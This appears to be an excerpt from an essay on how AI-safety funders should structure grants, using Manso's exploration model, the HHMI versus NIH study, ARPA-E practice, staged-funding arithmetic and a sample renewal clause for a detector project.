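In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. According to *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), Capecchi put almost all his effort into the third project. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked, and the reviewers of his renewal wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. He later wrote that if he had failed to get good data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly.

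Capecchi took the risk anyway, but a strict renewal will put some people off. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, explains why with a model of two periods, in each of which a worker succeeds or fails. The worker can use a conventional method with a known chance of success, p, or try a new one that is more likely to fail at first. If the new method succeeds once, its estimated chance of success rises to q, which is higher than p. If it fails, the worker can go back to the conventional method. When success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the new method is worth trying if its initial chance of success is at least

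p / (1 + q − p).

As an invented example, suppose p is 60% and q is 90%. The threshold is 0.6 / 1.3, or 46%, so a new method with a 50% chance of success in the first year is worth trying. It averages 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.25 successes over two years, compared with 1.2 for the conventional method.

Now suppose the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first year. The conventional method gives an expected 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.96 successes, and the new one gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The team does slightly better with the conventional method, and has a 60% chance of keeping its jobs instead of 50%. The new method loses its main advantage because a team that fails with it never gets to use what it learned.

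In Manso's model, the worker can also shirk. The threat of termination discourages shirking but also pushes people towards conventional methods, so he finds that it can either help or hinder exploration. The best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays well for later success. Someone who fails first and succeeds later should earn more than someone who does the reverse. The employer also has to give prompt feedback and commit to the contract, which is hard because the employer may be better off breaking it after a bad first year.

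Strict milestones make sense for AI-safety grants if the funder mostly fears that grantees will coast. But researchers who accept a nonprofit salary to work on AI risk, when they could earn more at an AI company, seem less likely to coast than to choose something publishable over something difficult.

### Howard Hughes and the NIH

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tested the theory on scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a nonprofit, appoints biomedical researchers for about five years and typically renews them at least once. It funds "people, not projects", so researchers can drop a failing idea without asking permission. At review they submit their five best papers and defend their work before a panel of leading scientists, who give detailed feedback. A typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for specified work, and was hard to renew after a failure.

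The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who depended on other grants, especially from the NIH. After the researchers removed people with no good counterpart in the other group, 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners remained. The researchers gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in field, career stage, past funding and earlier influential papers, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointment date.

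By the study's preferred estimates, HHMI scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, including 55% more in the most-cited 5% and 97% more in the most-cited 1%. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before the appointment. They moved to newer topics, and a wider range of journals cited them.

The two groups had similar output for the first three years after appointment, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. For a funder with a two-year cycle, this timing may be the most important finding, because a review in month twenty would have shown no benefit from the extra freedom.

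HHMI became stricter over time, ending 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remaining ones at the second. At those rates, about four in ten of its scientists would lose their appointment within two reviews. A scientist's achievements made a significant difference only at the second review, which fits Manso's advice to forgive early failure and reward later success.

The main objection is that HHMI's juries look for people who are about to do outstanding work, and those people might have outperformed their peers with NIH money too. Weighting by past papers and funding adjusts for recorded differences in talent, but a jury may see promise that the records miss. Azoulay and colleagues concede this and answer that picking rising stars would not explain why HHMI investigators also produced more flops, which one would expect if the appointment led them to take more risks. That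 is a reasonable reply, though juries could also favour people who are already inclined to take risks.

HHMI scientists also had very generous budgets, and they did not publish more papers per dollar than researchers on NIH grants. The study is therefore better evidence for the combination of money, freedom, feedback and patience than for patience alone.

A laboratory experiment can avoid the selection problem because the experimenter assigns the contracts. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, participants ran a lemonade stand, and those who could fail early without penalty and were rewarded for later success explored more. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of that group ended up with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those paid for performance throughout. However, the choice of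 a lemonade stand's location is much easier to score than research on AI models.

HHMI also chooses scientists who already have an outstanding record. An AI-safety funder that gives two little-known researchers five years of freedom takes a bigger risk on each. If the funder expects transformative AI within two or three years, it can't wait for an advantage that takes four years to appear.

### When a gate saves money and when it loses hits

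A funder that pays in stages saves money on failures but loses some hits. Suppose a project needs $1 million. The funder pays $200,000 first, and the other $800,000 only if outside groups use the work. As in the earlier example, 10 of every 100 projects are hits, and the indicator appears for 60% of hits and 20% of failures.

| | Full funding | Gate | Gate, if half of the failures pass |
|---|---|---|---|
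| Projects that receive the full $1 million | 100 | 24 | 51 |
| Total cost | $100m | $39.2m | $60.8m |
| Hits with full funding | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Hits per $1 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With the gate, the funder gets about 50% more hits per dollar but loses four of its ten hits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else it could do with the $60.8 million it saves.

If there are plenty of other applicants of the same quality, the gate is clearly better. With $100 million, the funder could start about 255 projects with the same gate and get 15 hits instead of 10.

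If only 100 projects are worth starting, the funder has nowhere equally good to spend the savings. Full funding then costs an extra $60.8 million and produces four more hits, at $15.2 million each. A funder that values a hit at more than that should fund all 100 projects to the end. AI safety may well be in this situation in some years. If new donors bring in billions of dollars faster than good teams form, a funder should be less willing to drop a team that has missed one milestone.

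The last column of the table shows what happens if failing teams learn to pass half the time. The funder pays $800,000 to 51 projects, and the gate still loses four hits and produces slightly fewer hits per dollar than full funding (0.099 compared with 0.100). In that case, the funder would do better to remove the gate or change the indicator.

A gate also needs an indicator that appears during the cheap stage. $200,000 might fund two researchers for eight months, and few outside groups would use their work that soon. Suppose the indicator appears in time for only 40% of hits, and still for 20% of failures. The funder then keeps four hits for $37.6 million, or 0.106 hits per $1 million, and loses the other six for almost no gain in hits per dollar. An independent test is a better choice for an early gate, because a tester can run it as soon as the code exists. The calculation leaves out staff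 who take other jobs while they wait for the decision.

Discretion can recover some of the lost hits. In the main example, 76 projects miss the indicator, and four of them are hits. The funder could have three experts read the work of each project for a combined $3,600 per project, or about $274,000 in all. If they recommend continuing 12 projects, including two of the hits, the funder would have eight hits for $49.1 million, or 0.163 per $1 million, which is better than the gate alone. The experts don't have to be very accurate to achieve this, since only two of their 12 picks are hits, though random choice would find fewer than one on average.

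### Staged money in AI safety

Large grants in AI safety sometimes follow smaller ones, as they did for Timaeus and Epoch AI. This sequence does not show that a milestone decided the larger grant, since the funder may have had more money by then or a higher opinion of the team.

Open Philanthropy's forecasting record suggests using discretion in renewal reviews, because staff usually scored their predictions at renewal but did not base funding decisions directly on them. ARPA-E took a similar approach, but its directors also talked to each team at least every quarter and could change the work while it was under way. A funder that checks its predictions only at renewal finds out whether a team met its targets when it is too late to help.

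An officer with 40 grants can't copy ARPA-E's schedule of quarterly meetings, which would mean 160 meetings a year. One call halfway through each grant, soon after the main test, would mean 40 calls in total. If the detector failed on one of the two new models, a call in month twelve would leave the team eight months to find out why before the renewal decision.

### A model renewal clause

The funder of the detector could combine these designs. It can commit to the full two years, use the independent test to make renewal easier instead of to end the grant, and pay for a soft landing. The grant agreement might read as follows, with invented terms:

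1. **Commitment.** The funder will pay the full $600,000 over 24 months, even if the detector fails the test in month twelve. It may stop earlier only if the researchers leave, spend the money on something else or report false results.
2. **Test.** In month twelve, a tester whom the funder chooses will run the code on two recent open models. The tester will send the results to both sides within two weeks, and the officer and the team will then discuss them.
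3. **Presumption of renewal.** If the detector passes, the funder will renew the grant at the same level in month twenty, unless it explains in writing why the next two years of work would be less valuable than other uses of the money.
4. **Review after a miss.** If the detector fails, the team will write at most two pages on what it learned and what it would do next. Three outside experts will read these pages and the work that the team names. The funder may then renew, redirect or end the grant, and will give its reasons.
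5. **Exit.** If the funder ends the grant, it will pay the team for three months beyond month 24.
6. **Expansion.** The team must apply separately for a larger grant, because passing the test does not show that more people would do more good work.

Under the fifth point, the researchers have seven months from the decision to find other jobs or funders. The extra three months cost $75,000. If the funder ended half of its grants, this would average $37,500 across all grants, or about 6% of the original sum. The protection is much shorter than HHMI's two years, but two researchers don't have a whole laboratory to close.

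The clause gives the team an automatic advantage for passing the test, but not when a developer confirms running the detector. This is because a friend could supply a confirmation, and a strong team may wait more than 18 months for one. The funder can still count a real confirmation in the team's favour during the review.

A funder of a very exploratory project could remove the test from the clause and hold the review later, for example after four years. A funder of routine software maintenance could instead make each payment depend on a working release. If many equally good applicants are waiting, a funder might also make continued funding depend on passing the month-twelve test, as the calculation above suggests. It should tell the team about this condition before they choose their method.

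### Changing a milestone

Some milestones will stop making sense. Developers might switch to a type of model on which the detector can't run, or another group might publish a better detector in month five. A team that has to chase the old target anyway wastes the rest of the grant. But if the team and the officer can change any target at any time, no grant will ever miss one. The funder could adopt these rules:

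- **Ask before the result is known.** The team can propose a new target until the tester starts work. After that, a miss counts as a miss, although the funder may still renew the grant.
- **Write down the reason.** "Developers no longer use these models" is a good reason, and so is "our experiments show that this method can't work, and here is a better one". "We are behind schedule" is a reason to move the date but not to lower the target.
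- **Keep the old target in the log.** The funder scores its original forecast as well as the new one. If it had put the chance of passing at 45% and the team drops the test, it records that the team did not pass and why.
- **Get a second opinion on easier targets.** Someone other than the grant officer approves any change that makes success more likely, since the officer also looks better when grantees succeed.
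- **Don't punish early success.** ARPA-E's directors could make later milestones harder when a team met the first ones easily. That keeps a project ambitious, but a team that expects it has a reason to hold back good results. The funder can suggest a harder goal and offer more money for it, while leaving the agreed test as it is.

Suppose the team learns in month nine that developers have stopped using one of the two models the tester had chosen. The team asks to replace it with a newer model, on which the detector is less likely to work. The officer can approve this alone, because the change makes the test harder. The log then shows the old forecast of 45%, the new one of 35%, and the reason. If the detector flags only 74% of the planted answers in month twelve, short of the 80% target, the experts read the work before the funder decides.

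Over many grants, a funder can also use the log to learn whether changing targets helps. ARPA-E could not determine this for its own projects. It recorded the category of each changed milestone, such as technical or cost, but did not systematically record why it changed. The National Academies' committee thought that answering the question would require both those reasons and a control group, which is very hard to create. A small funder can't easily create a control group either, but an officer can write down the reason for a change in a few minutes.
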